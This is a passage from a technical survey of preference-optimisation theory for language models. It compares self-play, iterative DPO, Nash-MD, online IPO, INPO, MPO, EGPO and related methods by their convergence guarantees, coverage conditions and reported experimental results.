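where $w$ is the largest spread between the highest and lowest error in any round. If the fit is perfect, $w$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero and we are back at the original guarantee.

Finding an approximate minimax winner therefore reduces to solving a regression problem well in every round, just as imitating the expert in DAgger reduces to predicting the expert's actions well. DAgger's bound multiplies the error rate by $uT$, where $u$ measures the harm a mistake does and $T$ is the length of the task. The self-play bound multiplies the typical error in a win rate by $\sqrt C$, where $C$ measures how much the training responses differ from the opponent's.

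More rounds do not reduce this last term. If the typical error in a win rate is 0.02, an opponent with $C = 4$ can gain an extra 0.04, which is tolerable. At $C = 400$ the term is 0.4, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. When all the training responses come from the current policy, $C$ becomes large for any opponent that often gives responses the policy has almost stopped giving. Over-confident updates therefore do harm beyond their own round. Once a million-to-one update has removed a response from the samples, the supervisor will probably not judge it again, so later rounds have little chance to restore it.

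### Where practical DNO leaves the theory

Rosset and colleagues did not use the soft-label loss in their experiments. Their practical version, DNO-Prct, runs as follows:

1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy, and add one from a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo.
2. Have GPT-4-Turbo score all six side by side on a six-point scale.
3. Pair each response that scores 5 or 6 with those that score at least 2 points lower. A 1-point difference is enough if the better response came from the policy itself.
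4. Mix in some pairs from earlier rounds, up to 30 per cent of the previous round's pairs and 15 per cent of those from the round before.
5. Train for at most one pass with the DPO loss, with the current policy as the reference.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on validation data.

This is iterative DPO with a particular way of choosing pairs, as Rosset and colleagues acknowledge. They justify replacing soft labels with hard ones by filtering for large margins. A hard label is a soft label of 1, but the soft label $\sigma(r_t(y) - r_t(y'))$ never exceeds 0.73. They therefore multiply the win rates by a constant $c$ and set the DPO coefficient to $\beta = c/\eta$ so that the target policy stays the same. If $c$ is about 9.2, a difference of 0.5 in win rates gives a label of 0.99. Smaller differences would need a larger $c$, which requires more data for the fit, so they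 keep only pairs with a clear winner.

The numbers do not fit the theory very well. Rosset and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 or 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 9.2$, the implied step size $\eta$ is 92. The self-play bound is vacuous when $\eta$ is above 4, because its step-size term, $\eta/8$, then exceeds $1/2$. The actual steps are smaller because training stops after one pass, but this means the stopping point determines their size.

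The scores are also a rough substitute for win rates. With five samples and one outside response, each policy response is compared with four others from the policy and one from GPT-4-Turbo. Even a perfect ranking would therefore measure success against a mixture of 80 per cent self-play and 20 per cent teacher, not in the symmetric game that the proof assumes. The pairs from earlier rounds reflect older policies, and the procedure ends by choosing a single policy, although the guarantee applies to the average. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the practical procedure approximates the exact update but does not inherit its guarantees.

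Some of these choices seem to matter less than expected. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 7 and the required margin from 1 to 5, and neither changed their main benchmark score by much more than 2 points. They trained each configuration only once, so variation between runs could hide small effects. Even so, the insensitivity to the margin fits poorly with the theoretical account, in which the filter is what makes the hard labels acceptable.

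Rosset and colleagues also warn about errors that no term in the bound covers. If something goes wrong in one round, such as a fault in the scoring, the next round trains on the damaged policy's output. The only remedy they found was to restart from the round that introduced the error, which is expensive when each round requires a large batch of GPT-4-Turbo judgements.

### When iterative DPO converges

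Iterative DPO has a stronger guarantee than the other methods if the supervisor's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse this case. They assume that the policy reaches the exact optimum in every round, so that

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

for a fixed hidden reward $r$. Let $\pi^\circ$ be a policy that maximises expected reward. Then

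$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\circ \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\circ \,\|\, \pi_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

so the policy gets closer to the optimum in every round in which it changes. Expanding the left side produces the two terms on the right, minus $1/\beta$ times the difference in expected reward between $\pi^\circ$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. That difference cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right side larger.

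The last step depends on how we define the optimum, and the paper makes a slip in defining it. Li and colleagues define it as the policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which spreads its probability over many responses and does not maximise the reward. With two responses whose rewards are 1 and 0, equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the first round gives the better response a probability of 73 per cent, which is exactly their optimum. The second round raises it to 88 per cent, and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.08. The inequality holds if $\pi^\circ$ always gives the response with the highest reward. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that response's probability, so the result means that the best response becomes more likely every round.

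We can also see this by multiplying the updates together. After $t$ exact rounds,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ lead to the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the reference resets, the KL penalty limits each step but not the total distance, and the policy ends up giving only the best response. Under Bradley-Terry preferences this response is also the minimax winner, so the final policy converges and there is no need for an average.

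The result fails without the Bradley-Terry assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves this for three responses with rock-paper-scissors preferences. The proof uses a general version of iterative DPO in which both the reference policy and the sampling policy can track the current policy to any chosen degree. Under some settings, the policy keeps cycling among the three responses instead of converging, even though the fitting problem is solved exactly in every round.

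## Regularised games and convergence of the final policy

The self-play theorem covers only the average of the policies from all rounds, but developers usually deploy the last one, which may still be cycling around the minimax winner. Most attempts to fix this change the game slightly by penalising both players for moving away from a fixed reference policy. The modified game has a single equilibrium, and the final policy of several algorithms converges to it, at least in theory.

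### A penalty for both players

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff and add the opponent's:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The two payoffs still add up to 1, so the game stays symmetric and its value is still $1/2$.

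Against a fixed opponent, finding the best reply is the same problem as the one behind DPO, with the win rate as the reward and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. At the symmetric equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

$$\pi^*_\tau(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*_\tau)}{\tau}\right)$$

The equilibrium policy appears on both sides of the equation, so we have to find it by iteration. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

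Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists and is unique. To see why there cannot be two, suppose $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, and add up the result over all responses, weighting each by $\pi(y) - \pi'(y)$. The left side becomes the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ plus the divergence from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. The right side is

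$$\frac{1}{\tau}\big[P(\pi \succ \pi) - P(\pi \succ \pi') - P(\pi' \succ \pi) + P(\pi' \succ \pi')\big] = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\tfrac12 - 1 + \tfrac12\right] = 0$$

Both divergences are therefore zero, and the two policies are the same.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium. In the earlier example, the supervisor prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.6. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibria are as follows:

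| Penalty $\tau$ | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 50.3% |
| None | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 50% |

With $\tau = 1$, the policy hardly moves from the reference, and C gets about a third of the probability instead of half. The last column shows how often the supervisor prefers the best possible opponent, without the penalty.

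We can bound this loss in general. Averaging the logarithm of the equilibrium equation over an opponent $q$ and over the equilibrium policy itself, then subtracting, gives

$$P(q \succ \pi^*_\tau) \;\le\; \frac12 + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If a kind of answer appears once in 10,000 reference samples, an opponent that always gives it has a divergence of about 9.2. With $\tau = 0.01$, the supervisor prefers that opponent's answers at most 59 per cent of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it gives no guarantee.

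Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, regard this bias as a defect because the policy no longer reflects the supervisor's preferences. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty much as in RLHF, on the grounds that a learned supervisor is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and add that a developer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe. If the supervisor is a learned model, the unpenalised equilibrium may partly consist of responses that it wrongly prefers. Accepting the bias is then reasonable, but with a reliable supervisor the bias only makes the policy worse.

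### Why the penalty stops the circling

Applying the multiplicative-weights idea to the penalised game gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\, \exp\big(\eta\, r_t(y)\big)$$

This is mirror descent, a general family of optimisation methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round moves the log-probabilities a fraction $\eta\tau$ of the way back to those of the reference policy before adding the win rates.

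In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the three-response example, updates with $\eta = 2$ and no penalty widen the loop by about 2 per cent a round. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same step size shrinks it by about 17 per cent a round, so the final policy spirals inwards. With $\tau = 0.01$, the damping is much weaker, and the policy settles only if $\eta$ is below about 2. A smaller penalty therefore reduces the bias but requires smaller steps, and without a penalty the final policy doesn't converge at any fixed step size.

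Wang and colleagues use a theorem of this kind from Sokota and colleagues. If $\eta \le \tau/L^2$, where $L$ measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in the policies, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by a factor of $1 + \eta\tau$ every round. Optimisation researchers call this exponential decrease a linear rate. It can still be slow. With $L = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and the largest allowed $\eta$, reducing the divergence a thousandfold takes about 700 rounds, and with $\tau = 0.01$ it takes about 69,000.

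### Nash-MD: playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent as well. Each round has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy by averaging their log-probabilities: $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Take a multiplicative-weights step from this geometric mixture, using win rates against the mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big)$.

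Plain mirror descent starts its step from the same mixture but measures win rates against $\pi_t$. With the mixture as the opponent, the convergence proof becomes very short. From the definition of the mixture,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \tilde\pi_t) \le (1-\eta\tau)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_t) + \eta\tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi_t \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

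and from the multiplicative-weights step, by Hoeffding's lemma,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{t+1}) \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \tilde\pi_t) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi^*_\tau \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big] + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

The equilibrium policy scores at least $1/2$ against any opponent in the penalised game, including $\tilde\pi_t$, so the two bracketed terms add up to at most zero. What remains is

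$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau \| \pi_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

The terms cancel only because the penalties and the win rates refer to the same policy, $\tilde\pi_t$.

Munos and colleagues state the result with $2\eta^2$ as the last term. They shrink the steps over time and bound the final policy's divergence from the equilibrium by $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds. With $\tau = 0.1$, this guarantees a divergence of at most 0.05 after about 16,000 rounds, and the sharper constant would reduce that to about 1,000. Neither figure depends on the number of possible responses. For plain mirror descent, they cite a convergence rate that depends on the reference policy's smallest non-zero probability, which is tiny for text.

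For language models, a policy gradient replaces the exact update. The policy generates one response, the mixture generates another, and the preference model's comparison of the two serves as the reward. The mixture weight can be set from 0, which is ordinary self-play, to 1, where the opponent is always the reference policy.

In a test on summarising forum posts, with another language model as judge, the policy trained with a weight of 0.125 performed best. Its summaries beat those from self-play 59 per cent of the time and those from a standard RLHF baseline 60 per cent of the time. The policy trained only against the reference beat the reference 94 per cent of the time but lost to self-play in 79 per cent of comparisons, so training against a fixed opponent produced a policy specialised in beating that opponent. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they present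 the results as an illustration rather than evidence that Nash-MD is superior.

They also compared averaged and final policies in a variant whose opponent uses a moving average of past parameters. The averaged policy beat the final one 66 per cent of the time at one averaging rate and 48 per cent at another, so averaging had no consistent advantage.

### Online IPO: a supervised loss with the same equilibrium

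Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is an offline method with a squared loss. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, moved it online by sampling both responses from the current policy. Write $h(y,y')$ for the log-ratio gap measured from the reference policy instead of the previous one. The loss for a labelled pair is

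$$\left(h(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

If the supervisor labels a pair many times, the target is $+1/(2\tau)$ when $y$ wins and $-1/(2\tau)$ when it loses. The best gap for that pair is therefore $(P(y \succ y') - 1/2)/\tau$. A policy must fit many such pairs at once, and a least-squares fit averages over the second response. This turns the preference probabilities into win rates against whichever policy supplied the samples:

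$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the sampling policy. With a fixed dataset, the formula gives the best reply to $\mu$. When $\mu$ is the policy being trained, the gradient vanishes only if the policy is the best reply to itself, which is the equilibrium condition. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in the penalised game. Online IPO's gradient uses both responses in each pair, which can make it less noisy than Nash-MD's.

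Online DPO generally has a different resting point from online IPO. Suppose there are two responses, the supervisor prefers the first 80 per cent of the time, and the reference policy gives them equally often. With a penalty of 0.1, online IPO settles at log-odds of 3, or about 95 per cent for the better response. Online DPO settles at log-odds of 13.9, as iterative DPO did in the earlier comparison of losses. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two responses, the two losses share a resting point only when the supervisor has no preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual RLHF solution is a resting point of online DPO.

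They also propose IPO-MD, which samples both responses from a geometric mixture of the trained and reference policies. Nash-MD samples only the opponent's response this way. If the mixture weight $\kappa$ is held constant, the fixed point shifts slightly. The mixture reaches the equilibrium of a game with penalty $\tau/(1-\kappa)$, and the trained policy is the best reply to that mixture. The same is true of the policy-gradient form of Nash-MD. The penalty is about 14 per cent larger than the intended $\tau$ at $\kappa = 0.125$ and twice as large at $\kappa = 0.5$.

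The existence of a stationary point does not prove that online IPO converges to it, and Calandriello and colleagues give no convergence rate. Sampling from the current policy throughout training also takes a lot of compute.

### INPO and MPO: one update, two methods

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, works in rounds. It fits plain mirror descent with a squared loss. The quantity to fit combines both anchors, the reference policy and the previous policy:

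$$h_t(y,y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\tau \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} - (1-\eta\tau) \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

For the exact next policy, $h_t(y,y')$ equals $\eta$ times the difference in win rates. In each round the developer does the following:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Have the supervisor label each pair once.
3. Minimise the average of $\left(h_t(y_w, y_l) - \eta/2\right)^2$.

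As with online IPO, averaging over many pairs recovers the win rates, so there is no need to estimate them for individual responses. SPPO and DNO do estimate them, which takes several comparisons per response. However, single labels are noisy. With $\eta = 10$, each label sets a target of 5 for the winner, even if the exact gap is 3. The squared loss at least keeps that target finite, unlike the DPO loss.

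Zhang and colleagues prove that the average policy's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided that no log-ratio to the reference policy exceeds a fixed bound. But they deploy the last policy, after three rounds. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) state that INPO's last policy converges at a rate of $1/T$, but object that nobody has verified the assumption about log-ratios and that it is not easy to enforce.

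Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, extend the update to image-generation models. They keep both anchors but replace the squared loss with a logistic one, which they call a surrogate for the exact target. Their loss therefore fits log-odds, as iterative DPO does, so its minimum is not generally the mirror-descent update from which they derive it.

Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), Wang and colleagues' method, shares its basic update with INPO. MPO has separate penalties for leaving the reference policy (the "magnet") and for leaving the current policy, but a result that Wang and colleagues quote shows that its update is plain mirror descent with a step size of $\eta/(1+\eta\tau)$. Zhou and colleagues list mirror descent as converging only on average and MPO as converging in the last iterate, but this difference comes from the theorems, not from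 how the methods update the policy.

MPO adds a way to reach an equilibrium of the original game. Once the policy reaches the penalised equilibrium, that equilibrium becomes the new reference policy and training starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that every such reset brings the policy closer to the set of unpenalised equilibria and that the sequence converges to one of them, but they give no rate of convergence. Near the minimax winner of the three-response example, a reset removes about 29 per cent of the remaining distance with $\tau = 0.1$, but only about 0.5 per cent with $\tau = 1$. A smaller penalty needs fewer resets, although each penalised game is harder to solve.

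The version that Wang and colleagues ran on language models loses part of this guarantee. It replaces the opponent and the reference policy together at fixed intervals and holds both constant in between. If training converges within an interval, the result is

$$\pi_{n+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_n(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi_n)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is the multiplicative-weights update with $\eta = 1/\tau$, whose policies cycle without converging when preferences are cyclic. To converge, the method would have to keep updating the opponent within each interval.

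Its practical results were nevertheless good. After three rounds of safety training on a model with 2 billion parameters, GPT-4o rated the trained model's responses better than the starting model's in 80 per cent of comparisons and worse in 10 per cent, with the rest tied. Training against a fixed opponent on the same number of prompts produced 30 per cent wins and 54 per cent ties. Holding the reference policy fixed also did much worse. However, resetting the reference policy lets the trained policy move further from its starting point, so the comparison does not show that it came closer to an equilibrium. Preference cycles may also be rare for safety, which is a fairly simple criterion.

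### Scoring against the next policy

Multiplicative weights circles because it scores responses against a policy that is out of date as soon as the update is complete. Suppose we could instead use win rates against the next policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})\big)$$

This is the proximal point method. In the three-response example with $\eta = 2$, it shrinks the loop by about 2 per cent a round, while the ordinary update widens it by about the same amount. Because the next policy appears on both sides of the update, each step requires solving a penalised game with $\pi_t$ as the reference and $\tau = 1/\eta$. MPO's resets are proximal point steps if each game is solved exactly.

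Two less compute-intensive methods forecast the next policy's win rates. Optimistic mirror descent bases the forecast on win rates from earlier rounds. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies it to language models as ONPO and proves a better bound than plain self-play's $1/\sqrt{T}$. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would take 100 rounds instead of 10,000. The bound still applies to the average policy.

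Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), Zhou and colleagues' method, takes a trial step to find out where the policy is heading:

1. Make an ordinary mirror-descent update in the penalised game, and call the result $\pi_{t+1/2}$.
2. Return to $\pi_t$ and make the update again, this time with win rates against $\pi_{t+1/2}$.

With exact win rates, the final policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ each round. If the reference policy is uniform and $\tau$ is small enough, the final policy also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the original equilibrium after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

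These rates depend implicitly on the number of possible responses, $|Y|$, because the theorem requires $\eta \le 1/(\tau + 2|Y| + 1)$. With $\tau = 0.1$, reducing the divergence a thousandfold takes about 490 rounds for three responses and about 138,000 for 1,000 responses. The bound is useless for text, where $|Y|$ is far larger.

Zhou and colleagues also analyse noisy win rates. Noise does not make the method diverge or change its convergence rate, but it adds a constant error of $4\sigma^2 \log(3|Y|)/\tau$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. Keeping this error small requires many labels. In the three-response case, keeping it below 0.05 would take about 440 comparisons for each response at every half-step.

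Zhou and colleagues implement EGPO for neural networks with two gradient steps on a version of the online IPO loss. Each step computes the gradient from a pair of responses, comparing both with a third response from the current or trial policy. The pair should be sampled uniformly from all responses. Otherwise, the size of each response's update depends on how often the policy already produces it, and the step no longer matches the exact update. Since most uniformly sampled text would be gibberish, they approximate uniform sampling by drawing from the ten most likely tokens, using a high temperature to make the less likely ones more common.

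The EGPO experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter model for ten passes over a set of safety prompts. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the reference policy 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for both Nash-MD and plain mirror descent and 72 per cent for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51 to 53 per cent of the time. The judge was the same preference model that supplied the training labels, so these win rates measure how well each method optimised that model's preferences, not whether people would prefer the responses.

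Implementation mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Nash-MD scored 73 per cent with the IPO-style loss and 55 per cent with its original policy gradient. MPO beat Nash-MD head to head despite scoring lower against the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues report this as evidence of non-transitive preferences, but the results do not form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference.

The table compares what the theorems cover. All the rates assume exact updates except the one for online IPO, which holds for a neural policy under conditions described below.

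| Method | Game solved | Policy covered | How the error shrinks | Samples for an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Original | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Several responses per prompt, compared with one another |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Last | $1/T$ | One response from the policy, one from the mixture |
| Online IPO | Penalised | Last, if the penalty is large enough | Exponentially | Two responses from the current policy |
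| INPO | Penalised | Average | $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Two responses from the previous policy |
| MPO | Penalised, then original through resets | Last | Exponentially between resets, no known rate overall | One response from the policy, one from a stored copy |
| ONPO | Original | Average | $1/T$ | New win rates, plus a forecast from earlier ones |
| EGPO | Penalised, or original with a small penalty | Last | Exponentially, or $1/T$ for the original game | Two batches, each with a varied pair and an opponent |

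### Other penalties and other games

The uniqueness argument works for any strictly convex penalty, so KL divergence from the policy to the reference is only one option. RSPO, a self-play method that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the developer choose others. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy, shows how much the choice matters. Its equilibrium satisfies

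$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{\tau}{\tau + \frac12 - P(y \succ \pi)}$$

The denominator has to be positive, so no response that the reference policy can produce beats the equilibrium more than $1/2 + \tau$ of the time, however rare it is. With $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is 60 per cent, whereas the usual penalty gave no useful limit for rare responses. The drawback is that bad responses keep more of their probability. At this $\tau$, a response that always loses keeps a sixth of its probability under the reference policy, but under the usual penalty it would keep less than 2 per cent if the policy's divergence from the reference is below 1. In training, the reversed penalty amounts to imitating samples from the reference policy.

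Some researchers instead turn the contest into a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower replies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) cites work of this kind by Choi and colleagues and by Pásztor and colleagues. If the follower sees the leader's response, it can answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. In the three-response example, the leader does best by always giving A, which loses to its strongest reply 60 per cent of the time, less often than B or C does. This solution is stable without randomness, but the leader no longer wins half the time. The main advantage is that the follower learns to improve on a given response, so it could be used to revise answers after deployment. However, the developer needs two policies, or one model trained for both roles, which loses part of the saving from single-player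 self-play.

Multiplayer variants score a policy against several opponents at once to try to make it perform well against a wider range of alternatives. If the payoff is the average of pairwise win rates and every player uses the same policy, the equilibrium condition is the same as in the two-player game. Any gain must then come from varying the opponents, for example by including earlier policies or models trained on other data.

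### Do the proofs cover neural policies?

Nearly all of these proofs, like the earlier self-play bounds, apply to policies stored as lookup tables, not neural networks. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore analyse gradient steps on a policy's parameters in the simplest form of self-play. Their results also apply to online IPO, because its gradients are the same up to scaling and clipping.

They need two main conditions. First, a small gradient must mean that the policy is close to optimal, which rules out plateaus and poor local optima. This holds for tables and for some restricted families of policies, but no one has shown it for large language models. Second, the penalty must be large enough:

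$$\tau m \ge G^2$$

Here $G$ limits how fast the policy's probabilities can change with its parameters, and $m$ measures how steep the objective is when the policy is far from optimal. If both conditions hold and the gradients are exact, the error shrinks exponentially.

When gradients are sampled, the proof also requires the batch size to grow in proportion to the number of steps taken. Smaller steps are enough to suppress the noise in ordinary training because the target is fixed, but in self-play a noisy step also changes the opponent, and therefore the best reply that defines the target.

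It is unclear whether the condition on $\tau$ is necessary or only needed for the proof. Tabular mirror descent does not need it, although its step size must still be small. When Tiapkin and colleagues simulated online IPO with small penalties, its error sometimes rose during training, which suggests that the instability is real.

Their remedy is to add a second penalty for moving away from a slowly changing copy of the policy. This is an approximate proximal point method, and its guarantee holds without a minimum $\tau$. The number of comparisons needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ without prompts. With prompts it grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error can take sixteen times as many comparisons.

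In the practical version, Nash Prox, the copy is a moving average of the policy's parameters. Its loss has the same two anchors as INPO's, except that the moving average replaces the previous policy. However, both responses come from the current policy throughout training, so win rates are always measured against the current policy.

In a simulated game with cyclic preferences and a neural policy, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. Online DPO diverged, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. The ranking was different on a 4-billion-parameter language model, with a larger model as judge. Nash Prox beat online IPO 56 per cent of the time and online DPO 53 per cent of the time. Online DPO beat online IPO 53 per cent of the time, although only online IPO aims for the equilibrium. This may be because cyclic preferences have little effect with ordinary prompts, so that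 stable optimisation matters more than the exact target.

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the language-model test because they estimated that the existing implementations would need around 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. The bottleneck for Nash-MD was sampling from the geometric mixture, and for EGPO it was repeatedly moving the optimiser's state in and out of memory.

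## Which responses are compared, and how often they are refreshed

Most convergence proofs for preference games treat win rates as known. In practice, a developer has to learn them from labels on a limited sample of responses, so the outcome depends on which responses the supervisor compares and how often the developer replaces them. Fresh samples from the current policy usually work better than a fixed dataset, though researchers disagree about why. With fresh samples alone, however, the supervisor never compares a response that the policy doesn't produce.

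### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the probability ratio from REBEL's guarantee. For a policy $\pi$ and training responses from a distribution $\mu$, it is

$$C(\pi, \mu) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient $C$ equals 1 when $\pi$ and $\mu$ are identical, and it is infinite if $\pi$ gives a response that $\mu$ never gives. If $\pi$ gives a certain kind of answer half the time and $\mu$ gives it once in 10,000 samples, $C$ is at least 5,000. If a learned reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the training responses, its average squared error on the responses of $\pi$ is at most $C\varepsilon$.

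This ratio is a strict measure for text because it treats every wording as a separate response. Kim and colleagues use a less strict version, which describes each response by $d$ numerical features and assumes that log-probabilities depend linearly on them. Coverage is the smallest $C$ for which the variance of the features, in every direction, is at most $C$ times as large under the target policy as under the sampling policy. With a single feature that marks the kind of answer in the example, the variance is 0.25 under the target policy and about 0.0001 under the sampling policy, so $C$ is about 2,500. The sampling policy no longer has to produce the target's exact responses, as long as its own responses vary in the same ways.

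### Why offline training needs more coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires one finite $C$ that works for every possible policy. Some policies always give the same response, so the training distribution must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires a finite $C$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

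DPO can provably fail completely without global coverage. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy assigns probability only to the first two. Training leaves the implied rewards of both too low by 0.1. This error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. But with $\beta = 0.1$, each response now has only $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, of the probability it should have. The remaining 63 per cent goes to the third response, which nobody has labelled, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

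Reinforcement learning on a reward model avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to give the third response. If the reward model's outputs lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, so local coverage is enough. For both DPO and reinforcement learning, the shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the global constant for DPO and the local one for reinforcement learning.

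The local coefficient can still be very large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence may reach 20. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of $e^{-20}$ is within that limit, and its coverage coefficient is about 485 million. The theorem therefore distinguishes a weak guarantee from no guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in practice.

This comparison uses no new labels, since the reward model is fitted to the same offline pairs that DPO uses. Song and colleagues used that observation to develop HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the divergence from 69 to 49. It still performed worse than PPO, so controlling the divergence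 accounts for only part of the online advantage.

Coverage in terms of features also helps explain how preference displacement can be beneficial. Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and raises that of the best response, which the dataset doesn't contain. This works because the quality of the missing response can be inferred from the features of the labelled ones. Otherwise, DPO could just as well shift the probability to a bad response.

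### How a loop improves its own coverage

Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version of on-policy DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of responses, the supervisor labels each pair once, and the developer fits the next policy to that batch alone. The reference policy stays fixed, so the target is the same in every round. The analysis assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, that the policy class is of the linear kind described above and contains the target, and that the target's responses vary in every feature direction.

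Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$. Up to constants and logarithms, one round gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

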